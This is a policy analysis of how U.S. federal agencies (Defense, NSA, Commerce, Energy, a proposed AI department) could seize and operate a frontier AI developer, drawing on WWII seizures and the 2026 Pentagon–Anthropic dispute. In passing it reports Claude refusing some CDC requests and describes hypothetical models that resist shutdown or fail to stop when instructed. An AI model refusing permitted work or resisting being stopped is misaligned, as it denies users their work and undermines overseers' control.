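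| Philadelphia transit, 1944 | Army | Three days | Troops, dismissal, job ban and draft |
| Oil refineries, 1945 | Navy | At once | Old terms kept |
| Meatpacking, 1946 | Agriculture Department | A few days | Companies accepted a raise afterward |
| Soft coal, 1946 | Interior Department | About eight days | New contract with the government |

Whether soldiers or civilians ran a plant does not explain much of this variation. Workers took from two days to a week to return in Army cases, and the meatpackers returned in a few days under the Department of Agriculture. At most seized plants workers saw only a few officers, and civilian agencies could raise the same flag. Some unionists also resented soldiers as strikebreakers. Preis (1945), a Trotskyist critic of Roosevelt, wrote that the Army had driven the North American strikers back to work "at the bayonet point."

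Workers probably responded more to the flag over a seized plant than to whether soldiers or civilians had raised it. Chalmers and Derber thought that getting defiant unions back to work depended largely on the flag's patriotic appeal, which the government had to use sparingly. Willcox and Landis doubted that flags and placards would be enough in peacetime, when workers would see the same employer profiting from the same wages. Railroad workers who called in sick under Army control in 1950 and 1951 gave some support to that doubt.

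Penalties are the best explanation for the Philadelphia result, but they cannot explain most returns to work because the government seldom used them. Workers may still have feared them. The threat of penalties was least convincing in the soft-coal mines, where miners held three short strikes during the 1943 seizures even though Roosevelt threatened to draft them.

Better terms mattered most when workers were united and hard to replace. They were not always necessary, since the refinery and tannery workers returned without them. In Philadelphia, the government had good reason to refuse the only terms that would have satisfied the strikers, so Hayes had to rely on force and penalties. The Army's advantage there was that it could send thousands of soldiers to guard and drive the streetcars on its own authority. A civilian operator would have had to ask the War Department for them.

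## Which federal agencies could run a frontier AI developer today?

No president had seized an AI developer by early December 2026. The federal government does not run any of these companies, but it buys from them, tests their models and restricts exports of the chips they depend on. Officials have also talked about the government owning shares in them. To run one, the government would need legal authority to take possession of the company and an agency with enough technical staff to give the company sensible orders. The laws that still allow seizure mostly favor the Defense Department, but Congress wrote them for factories and they fit a software company badly. The agencies with the most AI expertise have so far acted as customers, testers or advisers.

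### Stakes, contracts and regulation

In 2026, the idea closest to government ownership was a plan for the government to take stakes in AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a proposal for OpenAI to donate equity to the government to support a fund that would let Americans share in AI companies' profits. White House officials had reportedly been discussing the idea with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year. President Donald Trump confirmed the talks on June 5 and told reporters that a partnership with the public "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Earlier that week, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take half of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

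Owning a stake in a company is different from seizing it. Under the OpenAI plan, the government would own some of the shares and the company's executives would presumably stay in control. A 50 percent stake might let the government choose directors and so bring it closer to running the company, but a small stake would not let an official decide which model to train. The Commerce Department already accepts small stakes. In May 2026 it agreed to give nine quantum computing companies about $2 billion in grants in return for shares, and its stake in the chipmaker GlobalFoundries was reportedly about 1 percent.

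R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes "hard" nationalization, or outright government ownership, from "soft" nationalization through stakes or profit-sharing. It opposes both because officials would decide which firms and technologies to support. Temporary seizure fits neither category well, since it gives the government control without ownership.

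Contracts and regulation also don't let an agency run a company. A customer can insist on terms and leave if it doesn't get them, and a regulator can forbid a product or require a test, but the company's managers still decide what to do next. The administration's public policy in late 2026 was less restrictive than either. According to the Associated Press article *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), Trump said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which the industry would effectively police itself.

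### What the surviving laws allow

Under the 1952 steel seizure ruling, a president would need authority from Congress to seize a developer. Four existing laws are the most likely sources of that authority.

| Law | Who acts | What the government may do | Can it operate a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act of 1950, Title I | The president; by a 2012 order, the Secretary of Commerce for most goods and services | Put defense orders ahead of others, make capable firms accept them, and allocate materials, services and facilities | No |
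| Selective Service Act of 1948, section 18 | The president, through any agency | Order articles or materials for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program, and take the plant of a firm that refuses or fails to supply them | Yes |
| Title 10 of the U.S. Code, mobilization provisions | The president, through the Secretary of Defense | In war or when war is imminent, order military supplies and take a plant whose owner refuses | Yes |
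| Communications Act of 1934, section 706 | The president, through any department | After a proclamation, close, use or control radio and wire communication facilities | Only communications facilities |

Officials mention the Defense Production Act more often than any other law, but it no longer allows seizure. The original act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Most of what remains of the act expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

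Executive Order 13603, which President Barack Obama signed in 2012, divides the power over priority orders among several departments. The Secretary of Energy holds it for energy, the Secretary of Transportation for civilian transport, and the Secretary of Commerce for everything that no other department covers, which would normally include AI services. Commerce lets the Defense and Energy departments place their own priority orders under its rules. Before anyone can use the power to support a military program, the Secretary of Defense must find that the program is necessary or appropriate for the national defense. Even a priority order for a military AI system therefore involves both a civilian and a military department.

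Under Commerce Department rules, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or if it does not supply the item ordered. A developer that always limits how customers use its model could argue that a version without those limits is a different product on different terms. The government could reply that the Defense Production Act covers any firm capable of doing the work. Even if the government won, the company's own managers would fill the order.

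Section 18 of the Selective Service Act lets the president seize a company's plant, even in peacetime, and operate it through any agency if the company refuses or fails to fill a government order. The president must first decide that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security, and Congress must have authorized the purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work now belongs to the Energy Department. He could therefore choose Commerce or Energy to run the plant, although the goods would have to be for military or nuclear use. The word "fails" might also cover a company whose managers were willing to fill the order but whose engineers had walked out.

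The wording causes two problems for a seizure of an AI developer. First, section 18 covers "articles or materials," and it is unclear whether a trained model is either. Judges similarly disagreed in 1945 over whether Montgomery Ward was engaged in "production," so a court's ruling would be hard to predict. Second, the president may take only a facility belonging to the company that received the order, and AI developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. An agency that seized only the developer might get its offices and models without the data centers they run on, so the government would probably need separate orders to the cloud companies.

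The mobilization provisions of Title 10 come from section 120 of the National Defense Act of 1916. They now require the president to act through the Secretary of Defense, so he could not use them to put a developer under Commerce or Energy. They apply only in war or when war is imminent, and they refer to plants that can manufacture arms, ammunition or other necessary supplies for the armed forces. That language fits an AI developer even less well than section 18's does. Title 10 also preserves the 1916 power over transportation that Truman used for the railroads, which the president must now also exercise through the Secretary of Defense.

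Section 706 of the Communications Act names no particular officer. The president may use it for radio stations in many kinds of national emergency, but for wire communications only during a war or threat of war. The section might cover the network connections that carry a chatbot's answers to its users. Using it to direct research or train a new model would be a considerable stretch, and the power to close facilities may be more relevant to AI than the power to run them.

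### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has the clearest procurement interest in AI. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the Department's close work with Anthropic. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department had a special version called Claude Gov. After an 18-month review, the Department cleared the company to support Top Secret projects. In July 2025, the Department's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

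By then the Department had much of what it needed to use a frontier model, including secure systems and a supplier with a security clearance, but it had far less experience making one. Anthropic trained Claude Gov, and the Department used it through Anthropic's partners.

Their dispute began in fall 2025, when the Department asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Under Secretary Emil Michael for three months. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI could do.

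On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from the Department and its contractors. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label.

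Hegseth treated Claude as dangerous to the military in his first threat and as essential to it in his second. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, considered the two threats inconsistent. They make more sense as bargaining tactics, since either would pressure Anthropic to change its terms, but neither would have put officials in charge of the company.

Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that he had many other suppliers, which may be one reason he threatened to cut the company off instead of taking it over. The Army Air Forces did not have the option of cutting off Air Associates in 1941. But the Defense Department was not entirely free to drop Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Department's chief information officer allowed up to 180 days to remove the company's products. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic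 PBC v. United States Department of War* notes Anthropic's complaint that the Department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two procurement laws, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government had defended its actions with a single four-page memo. It had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude inside military systems, and now argued only that it could not trust the company. Lin also blocked Trump's ban on the use of Anthropic's products across the government, but she accepted that the Department could choose any AI supplier.

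On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Department under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) had made a related argument against Lin's decision, that the military faces real uncertainty when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

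The facts in Lin's order make the worry about dependence less persuasive in this case, though it is reasonable in general. Anthropic limited the Department's use of Claude only by contract. The company could not enforce those limits technically or see directly how the Department used Claude, and the monitoring tool in Claude Gov could not interfere with the model. A model could still refuse a task because of how Anthropic had trained it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

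Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request. Lin found that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, even while it defended the label in court.

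The case also suggests how some of the industry's workers see the Department. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Their companies compete with Anthropic, so they were not simply defending their employers' business. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief in Anthropic's support. Filing a brief is a mild form of protest, and it does not show how many employees would refuse to work under military control.

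### The National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government communications, is part of the Defense Department. The civilian director of national intelligence also oversees its work. The NSA may know more about the developers' unreleased systems than any other agency does.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. It compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime but does not identify a law that gives the NSA this power. A developer might comply without one because it wants government contracts and has seen what happened to Anthropic.

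In December 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarized a New York Times report that the NSA had asked the two companies some weeks earlier to stop their research on cryptography. The agency wanted any further work to be done by a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration and writes that private talks had been going on since the summer.

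OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not announce a pause, and it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

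If the NSA's request worked, it was because the companies cooperated. They had reported the findings themselves, and they still employed the researchers and controlled the computers. An agency running the companies could have ordered the research to stop, but it would have needed to understand the work well enough to know what to stop. The NSA probably could have understood this subject well enough to do that.

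VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models for dangerous behavior and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at its Maryland headquarters. This is one journalist's assessment, apparently based on private conversations, and it concerns only model testing and encryption. Running a developer would also mean paying thousands of employees, serving commercial customers and deciding what to train next. The NSA has little public record of doing such work for a private company.

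Trump has given intelligence officials a larger part in AI policy. In October 2026 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a federal AI task force. According to the Associated Press, its members include Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The task force's job is to coordinate federal work on AI, and the announcement did not give it power to run a company.

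### The Commerce Department

Commerce has more regular contact with the AI industry as a whole than most civilian departments. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests advanced models and works with developers to measure the models' risks. The center's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The companies told both the center and the NSA about their progress in cryptography.

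The center relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. Its employees can evaluate models and advise companies on making them safer, but they have no general power to give company managers orders. It also has far fewer people than the NSA.

The Commerce Department's stronger legal powers belong to its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau controls exports of advanced chips and some other technology, and it investigates companies that break the rules. It also administers priority orders under the Defense Production Act. These powers let it affect where a developer's chips go and whose orders a supplier must fill first. Employees who handle export licenses would know a good deal about the supply chain but much less about managing a research laboratory.

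The Commerce Department would start with somewhat more relevant knowledge than it had at Montgomery Ward in 1944, because it already employs people who test AI models. Its position might be closer to the one it had in the 1952 steel seizure. If the developer's managers cooperated, it could probably supervise them through a small office like Secretary Sawyer's. If they refused, it would have to find replacements from other companies or agencies, since neither its testing center nor its export bureau was set up to run a business.

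### The Energy Department

The Energy Department has the strongest record among civilian agencies of running large, secret technical projects. Its 17 national laboratories, most of which it owns, design nuclear weapons, operate some of the world's fastest supercomputers and employ thousands of scientists with security clearances. The department already has computing sites and security procedures that Commerce would have to borrow or build.

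The Department of Energy also has a long-standing way to bring in outside managers. Contractors, often universities or companies formed for the purpose, run 16 of its 17 laboratories, while the department funds and oversees the work. The nearest examples among the wartime seizures are the Navy's use of Todd Shipyards in Los Angeles and the Army's use of the Murray Company at S. A. Woods. The department would have an advantage over both services because it already supervises such contractors and would not have to devise the arrangement during a dispute. But it chooses its laboratory contractors in advance, and they want the job, whereas a seized developer might have hostile managers and employees who could easily find work elsewhere.

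The Department of Energy has worked with AI developers mostly as a scientific partner. Its nuclear security agency helped Anthropic build a tool to detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory has run OpenAI models on one of its supercomputers. These projects gave both sides some experience handling sensitive information together, but operating either company would be a much larger job.

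A seized company run by the department would still need most of its commercial computing. The department's largest machines are much smaller than the data centers where leading companies train their models, and they are already used for scientific and weapons work.

The Department of Energy's legal powers over AI are indirect. In an emergency, the secretary can order power plants to generate electricity, which data centers need, but this power does not extend to the companies inside the data centers. Under the Defense Production Act, the secretary's own authority over priorities covers energy. Section 18 is more promising because it covers orders for the nuclear weapons program. The department could both place the order and operate the company if a court accepted that an AI model was an article or material.

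### The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a new department that would deal only with AI. Sanders' office announced their bill on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the two introduced it later that month. Congress has not passed it.

Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a new cabinet-level agency with an advisory board of independent experts. The bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the government. It would also pause advanced AI development until the agency had rules and a review process in place.

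The agency would monitor frontier models throughout their existence. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligent system. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty."

These powers would make the agency an unusually forceful regulator, but the summary does not propose that it run a developer or take over its business. To supervise changes to a model, the agency would need engineers who could work closely with the company and check whether a dangerous ability was gone. Some of those engineers might later be useful to an agency operating a developer, but the new regulator would first have to hire them, probably in competition with the companies it regulated.

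## Would a military or a civilian agency suit a frontier AI developer better?

Wartime seizures usually followed strikes, but a strike is an unlikely reason to seize an AI developer. A president would be more likely to act because foreign spies were stealing the company's work, because officials thought a new model was too dangerous to release, or because the company refused the government's terms. The company's leaders might welcome help against spies, but in a dispute over safety or terms, they would think the government was wrong. The closest parallels are therefore seizures of companies whose management refused to comply with the government, such as S. A. Woods and Montgomery Ward. In such a dispute, the usual wartime practice of appointing the company's own president as government manager would probably fail.

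### How an AI developer differs from a seized plant

An AI developer depends on particular employees more than a shell plant did. At S. A. Woods, the Army could bring in a maker of cotton machinery and keep producing shells. Comparatively few people know how to train a leading AI model, and rival companies would be glad to hire them. Workers in seized plants could also quit, but in 1944 a man who quit risked losing his draft deferment. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor.

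AI staff have also acted together over who ran their company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. Many of them owned shares that would have lost value without him, so loyalty was not their only motive. An operator that removed a popular chief executive would still have to prepare for a similar threat.

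A developer's most valuable property is easy to move. It consists largely of model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. These are computer files, so an employee with the right access could copy them, and anyone with a copy and enough chips could run the model. The government could likewise keep using a seized model after most of the staff had left, but it would soon need those people to build a newer one. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out that models lose their value within months as newer ones appear.

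Most of a frontier AI developer's customers are civilians, which makes it more like Montgomery Ward than like a shell plant. Serving civilians also changes the safety decisions an operator would face. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose harm follows directly from a decision to launch them. Much of the harm from AI would come later, when people misused a model that a company had already released. An operator's hardest safety decisions would therefore be about which ordinary commercial products to release, to whom and with what limits.

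### Would AI staff work for a military operator?

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Hundreds of employees signed an open letter against it and several resigned, which led Google not to renew the contract. The Pentagon continued the project with Amazon and Microsoft, which took over Google's work, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

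The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic set off a new round of protest in 2026. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on February 27. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By March 10 there were nearly 900. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the company's deal with the Pentagon.

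Google then agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." Close to 600 employees signed a letter of protest when news of the likely deal leaked, and about a thousand had signed by early May, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Google did not give way this time, and current and former employees said they had less influence than in 2018. Layoffs had weakened their position, Google had shut down many internal mailing lists, and companies hoped AI might replace some engineers.

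After that, people left one at a time. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported that a Google director resigned in June. Alex Turner, a research scientist at the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, described in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. Two more DeepMind employees, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Liguori had joined to work on electrical grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that she used sick leave and vacation days to stop work the day after Google announced the contract. Tens of thousands of railroad workers had used the same tactic against the Army in 1950.

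The protesters were a small share of Google's workforce, and signing a letter is easier than resigning. But some unhappy employees may have kept quiet. Liguori told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticize Google for the rest of her life, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), which quotes the BBC report at length. A colleague who stayed thought early-career workers could fill the vacancies. That may be true of Google, which has time to recruit, but it would do little to help an operator in the first weeks of a seizure.

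Older surveys found less hostility to military work than the protests might suggest. *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares two of them. In CSET's 2019 survey of AI professionals, 38 percent felt positive about working on Defense Department projects and 40 percent felt neutral. In a 2021 survey of software engineers by the research organization RAND, most were comfortable with a wide variety of military uses, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised. Only about one in a hundred people contacted answered each survey, so the results may not be representative. Both surveys also predate today's models, and neither covered how people would feel if the military took charge of their employer.

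The reasons people gave are probably more useful than the percentages. CSET's respondents found the risk of causing harm the most convincing reason to refuse defense work. Their next most common concern was losing a say over matters such as publication, pay and project goals, which could also happen under a civilian operator. They were more willing to do defense-funded work if it had humanitarian uses or consisted only of basic research.

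The companies seem less troubled. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), based on a survey and interviews, found that the cost and difficulty of defense contracts put firms off more than ethical concerns did. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that government records The Intercept sued for show close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Most employees of these companies have stayed while their employers did military work.

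A military operator would therefore probably keep most of the staff at first but lose some people it could not easily replace. The number who left would depend largely on how it used the technology. A civilian secretary who let the armed forces use a model for domestic surveillance would offend many of the same people, while officers who only guarded the company's networks might offend few.

### How the Army lost control of atomic research

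Congress faced a similar choice in 1945 and 1946, when it had to decide who would control the atomic program in peacetime. The Army had run the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but outsiders did much of the work. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide built and operated huge plants under federal supervision.

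In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted. It proposed a part-time commission of nine members and a full-time administrator with wide powers. Military officers could hold any of these posts, and people who broke the secrecy rules could go to prison for years. May tried to finish his committee's hearings in a single day.

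The bill alarmed many of the project's scientists. They had accepted Army secrecy as a wartime necessity, including rules against discussing their work with colleagues in other sections, but they did not want it to govern their field permanently. They formed a national federation, went to Washington and lobbied members of Congress and reporters. The chemist Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate, called the bill totalitarian. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi at first supported it, partly because they wanted a law soon. Many scientists were already leaving the project for universities, which gave the government a practical reason to listen to the objections.

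Truman withdrew his support for the bill. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that called for five full-time civilian commissioners and gave the armed forces almost no role. Robert Patterson, who had defended the seizure of S. A. Woods and was now Secretary of War, objected to shutting the military out. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada in February 1946 helped his side. Senator Arthur Vandenberg then proposed a military board that could review the commission's work, and after more protests the Senate limited the board's review to military uses of atomic energy.

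Truman signed McMahon's bill on August 1, 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army at the start of 1947. The armed forces kept considerable influence. Their liaison committee could object to the commission's decisions on military matters, and the Secretaries of War and the Navy could take a disagreement to the president. The head of the commission's weapons division had to be a military officer, and the president could order the commission to deliver bombs to the services. The act also imposed strict secrecy, with the death penalty for the worst offenses. Civilian control was evidently compatible with tight security, and the country built thousands of nuclear weapons under it.

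The precedent has clear limits because the government was moving its own project from one agency to another, with no hostile owner or commercial customers involved, and Congress had most of a year to debate. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, thinks the analogy with atomic energy breaks down rather quickly because private companies hold most of the intellectual property in AI and make most of the investments. The 1946 act is more helpful on the narrower question of how to put civilians in charge while giving the armed forces a defined role.

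### The case for each operator

The R Street Institute opposes nationalization in any form, and so would reject any operator, military or civilian. It would rely on generally applicable regulation instead. That position is reasonable for routine or permanent control, but less convincing if a company has defied a lawful safety order, because regulation has then already failed. Supporters of nationalization disagree about who should run the companies, and few of their proposals concern a temporary seizure.

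**The military.** Gibbons notes that in 2024 a congressional advisory commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project for advanced AI, although it did not propose seizing a company. The military's main advantages would be speed, staff with security clearances, and experience protecting secrets from foreign intelligence services. If spies had already infiltrated a company, these advantages might matter more than anything else in the first few days.

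But the military would be a poor judge of its own product. The Defense Department wants to use these models and spent much of 2026 pressing developers to drop their limits. According to Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher whom Nolan interviewed, Google must remove technical safeguards that block a lawful government use. A military operator could remove them without asking anyone. In the 1940s, the Army's need for shells gave it a good reason to keep a shell plant running. Its need for AI could discourage it from holding back a useful but dangerous model. Gibbons also warns against leaving such decisions to single individuals, and replacing a chief executive with a general would not solve that problem.

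Public support would be uncertain as well. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a February 2026 poll of 1,976 adults by the technology policy think tank ITIF, found that 45 percent opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply and 35 percent supported it. Opposition was 57 percent among Democrats and 29 percent among Republicans. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 17 percent of voters thought the military should be able to use any important American technology whether or not the company agreed. The pollsters asked these questions during or about the Anthropic dispute, so some respondents were probably judging the administration. The results also don't show whether a civilian operator would be more popular.

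The Commerce Department knows civilian markets, already tests AI models and has no weapons programs. Staff and customers would probably find it the least alarming choice. But it has few people who could replace hostile managers, the same problem it had at Montgomery Ward.

Commerce would also have a conflict of interest. Its testing center depends on the cooperation of developers. If Commerce were running one of them, the others might fear that their secrets would reach a competitor, and the government could lose information about the rest of the industry. A strict barrier between the testers and the operators would help, but only if the other developers trusted it.

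Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, makes the fullest case for the Energy Department, although he is writing about partnerships, not seizures. The department inherited the Manhattan Project's use of contractors, and about 14,000 federal officials now supervise more than 95,000 contractor employees. It has protected nuclear secrets for nearly 80 years. Its Idaho laboratory helps competing companies design reactors without revealing any company's secrets to the others, which is close to what the department would have to do in AI. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* adds that the laboratories' supercomputers can run physical simulations to produce new data for training models.

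Schneier and Sanders would go further and turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public institutions like the national laboratories if the companies failed financially. A separate public utility would run the computers. Schneier and Sanders would match pay to the civil service's, and employees who objected could leave. This pay policy might be acceptable after a market collapse, when few rivals were hiring. During a seizure it would drive away people the operator needed, so the Department of Energy would do better to keep the existing pay, as the wartime agencies usually did.

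The Department of Energy has other drawbacks. Poneman writes that it has traditionally developed supercomputers in six-year cycles, while chipmakers now plan new AI chips every year. Most of the department's work relates directly or indirectly to nuclear weapons, so employees who object to military research may not regard it as a civilian agency. It would also need a contractor that understood frontier AI, and the obvious candidates are the seized company's competitors.

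Congress could design a new agency to run the developer, with several commissioners, competitive pay and regular oversight. It would have more legitimacy than a department that a president chose in a hurry. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo program as a model because it drew on the whole of society. Trump has floated an "AI Force," but in the social media post quoted in *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry* (Graham 2026), he writes of helping AI and watching over it, not of running companies.

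The drawback of a new agency is the time it takes to set up. McMahon's bill took more than seven months to become law, and the commission needed another five to take over an organization that already existed. A new agency could take over a seized developer from another operator, but it could not rescue one in an emergency unless Congress had already created it.

The government could put a civilian in charge of an AI developer's research, releases and customers, and have the military protect its weights and networks. Military officers have worked under civilian leaders in this way before. In 1946 naval officers administered the coal mines for the secretary of the interior, and in the 1960s an Air Force general, Samuel Phillips, directed the Apollo program inside NASA.

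The danger is that whoever controls access to the weights may end up controlling the company. Security officers could block a researcher or a product by calling it a risk, and a civilian head without technical staff would find it hard to dispute that. Written limits on the officers' authority would help, as would a rule like the one in 1946 that sends serious disagreements to the president. Even so, this looks like the best of the five arrangements, because the military would protect the company without judging the safety of a model it wants to use more than any other customer does. The Energy Department would probably be a better civilian head than Commerce, since it is used to working with secrets and contractors. Commerce could then keep testing models from the whole industry.

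### A hypothetical first month

Suppose Congress has passed a law that allows temporary seizure, and the president orders a developer to hold back a new model until government testers have examined it. The chief executive refuses, loses in court and refuses again, and the company's other leaders won't cooperate either. In one version, the president puts a general from the Defense Department in charge. In the other, he chooses a civilian manager from the Energy Department and lends that manager a military security team.

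Soldiers guarding the building would achieve little on the first day. Sewell Avery kept running Montgomery Ward by telephone, and today's executives could do much more from a laptop at home. The operator would have to cut off their accounts, control who could reach the weights, and get the cloud companies to block large data transfers. A military operator could use its own department's specialists at once, while a civilian one might lose a day as two departments argued about who gave the orders. That could be long enough for someone to copy the weights. The president could avoid much of this delay by setting out the security team's duties in the seizure order.

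A military or civilian operator would need help from some of the company's engineers, because outsiders would not know how its systems fit together. Carelessly locking out all employees could also shut down the service for millions of users.

Staff would begin to leave in the first two weeks. The general might require everyone who handled the weights to have a security clearance. Clearances generally require American citizenship and can take months, so this rule would immediately exclude many foreign researchers. Some employees who had opposed military uses would resign. The civilian manager could keep the old access rules, log every use of the weights and promise that nobody would have to work on weapons. But if the dismissed chief executive started a new company and offered people jobs, the civilian might lose nearly as many staff as the general. OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that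 loyalty to a leader can strongly influence whether staff stay.

Testing would take up much of the second and third weeks. Either operator could call on the NSA, Commerce's testing center and the national laboratories. The company's own safety researchers would know the model best, so testing would slow if they left. If the tests showed that the model was very good at breaking into protected networks and sometimes failed to stop when instructed, the Defense Department would have an obvious interest in its hacking ability and a strong reason to worry about its failure to stop.

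If a general ran the developer, the Defense Department would decide both whether a model was safe enough and whether to use it. It might keep the model from the public but start using it in secret before anyone had fixed its safety problems. If a civilian in the Energy Department ran the developer, the Defense Department would have to ask for access, and the Secretary of Energy could refuse until the tests were finished. This would be a modest safeguard, because the president could overrule or dismiss the secretary, but it would at least force the president to make the decision and create a dispute that Congress could investigate.

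Customers would mostly want the older models to keep working, and either operator could leave those unchanged. Businesses would ask who could now read their data. Foreign customers would have particular reason to distrust a firm run by a general, and many could switch to a competitor. A seized firm normally runs on its own revenue, but an AI developer has enormous computing bills, and Schneier and Sanders doubt that the leading companies can ever be sustainably profitable. If enough customers left, the operator would need money from Congress within months.

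The testers might have finished by the end of the month, but the government could not safely leave until the owners accepted the order. The operator could press the directors to appoint new leaders, as the War Department did at Air Associates. If the directors refused, the seizure could drag on as it did at S. A. Woods. Civilian agencies also risk staying too long. Klaassen (2026) writes in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* that the federal government now has stakes in 40 companies and no exit strategy.

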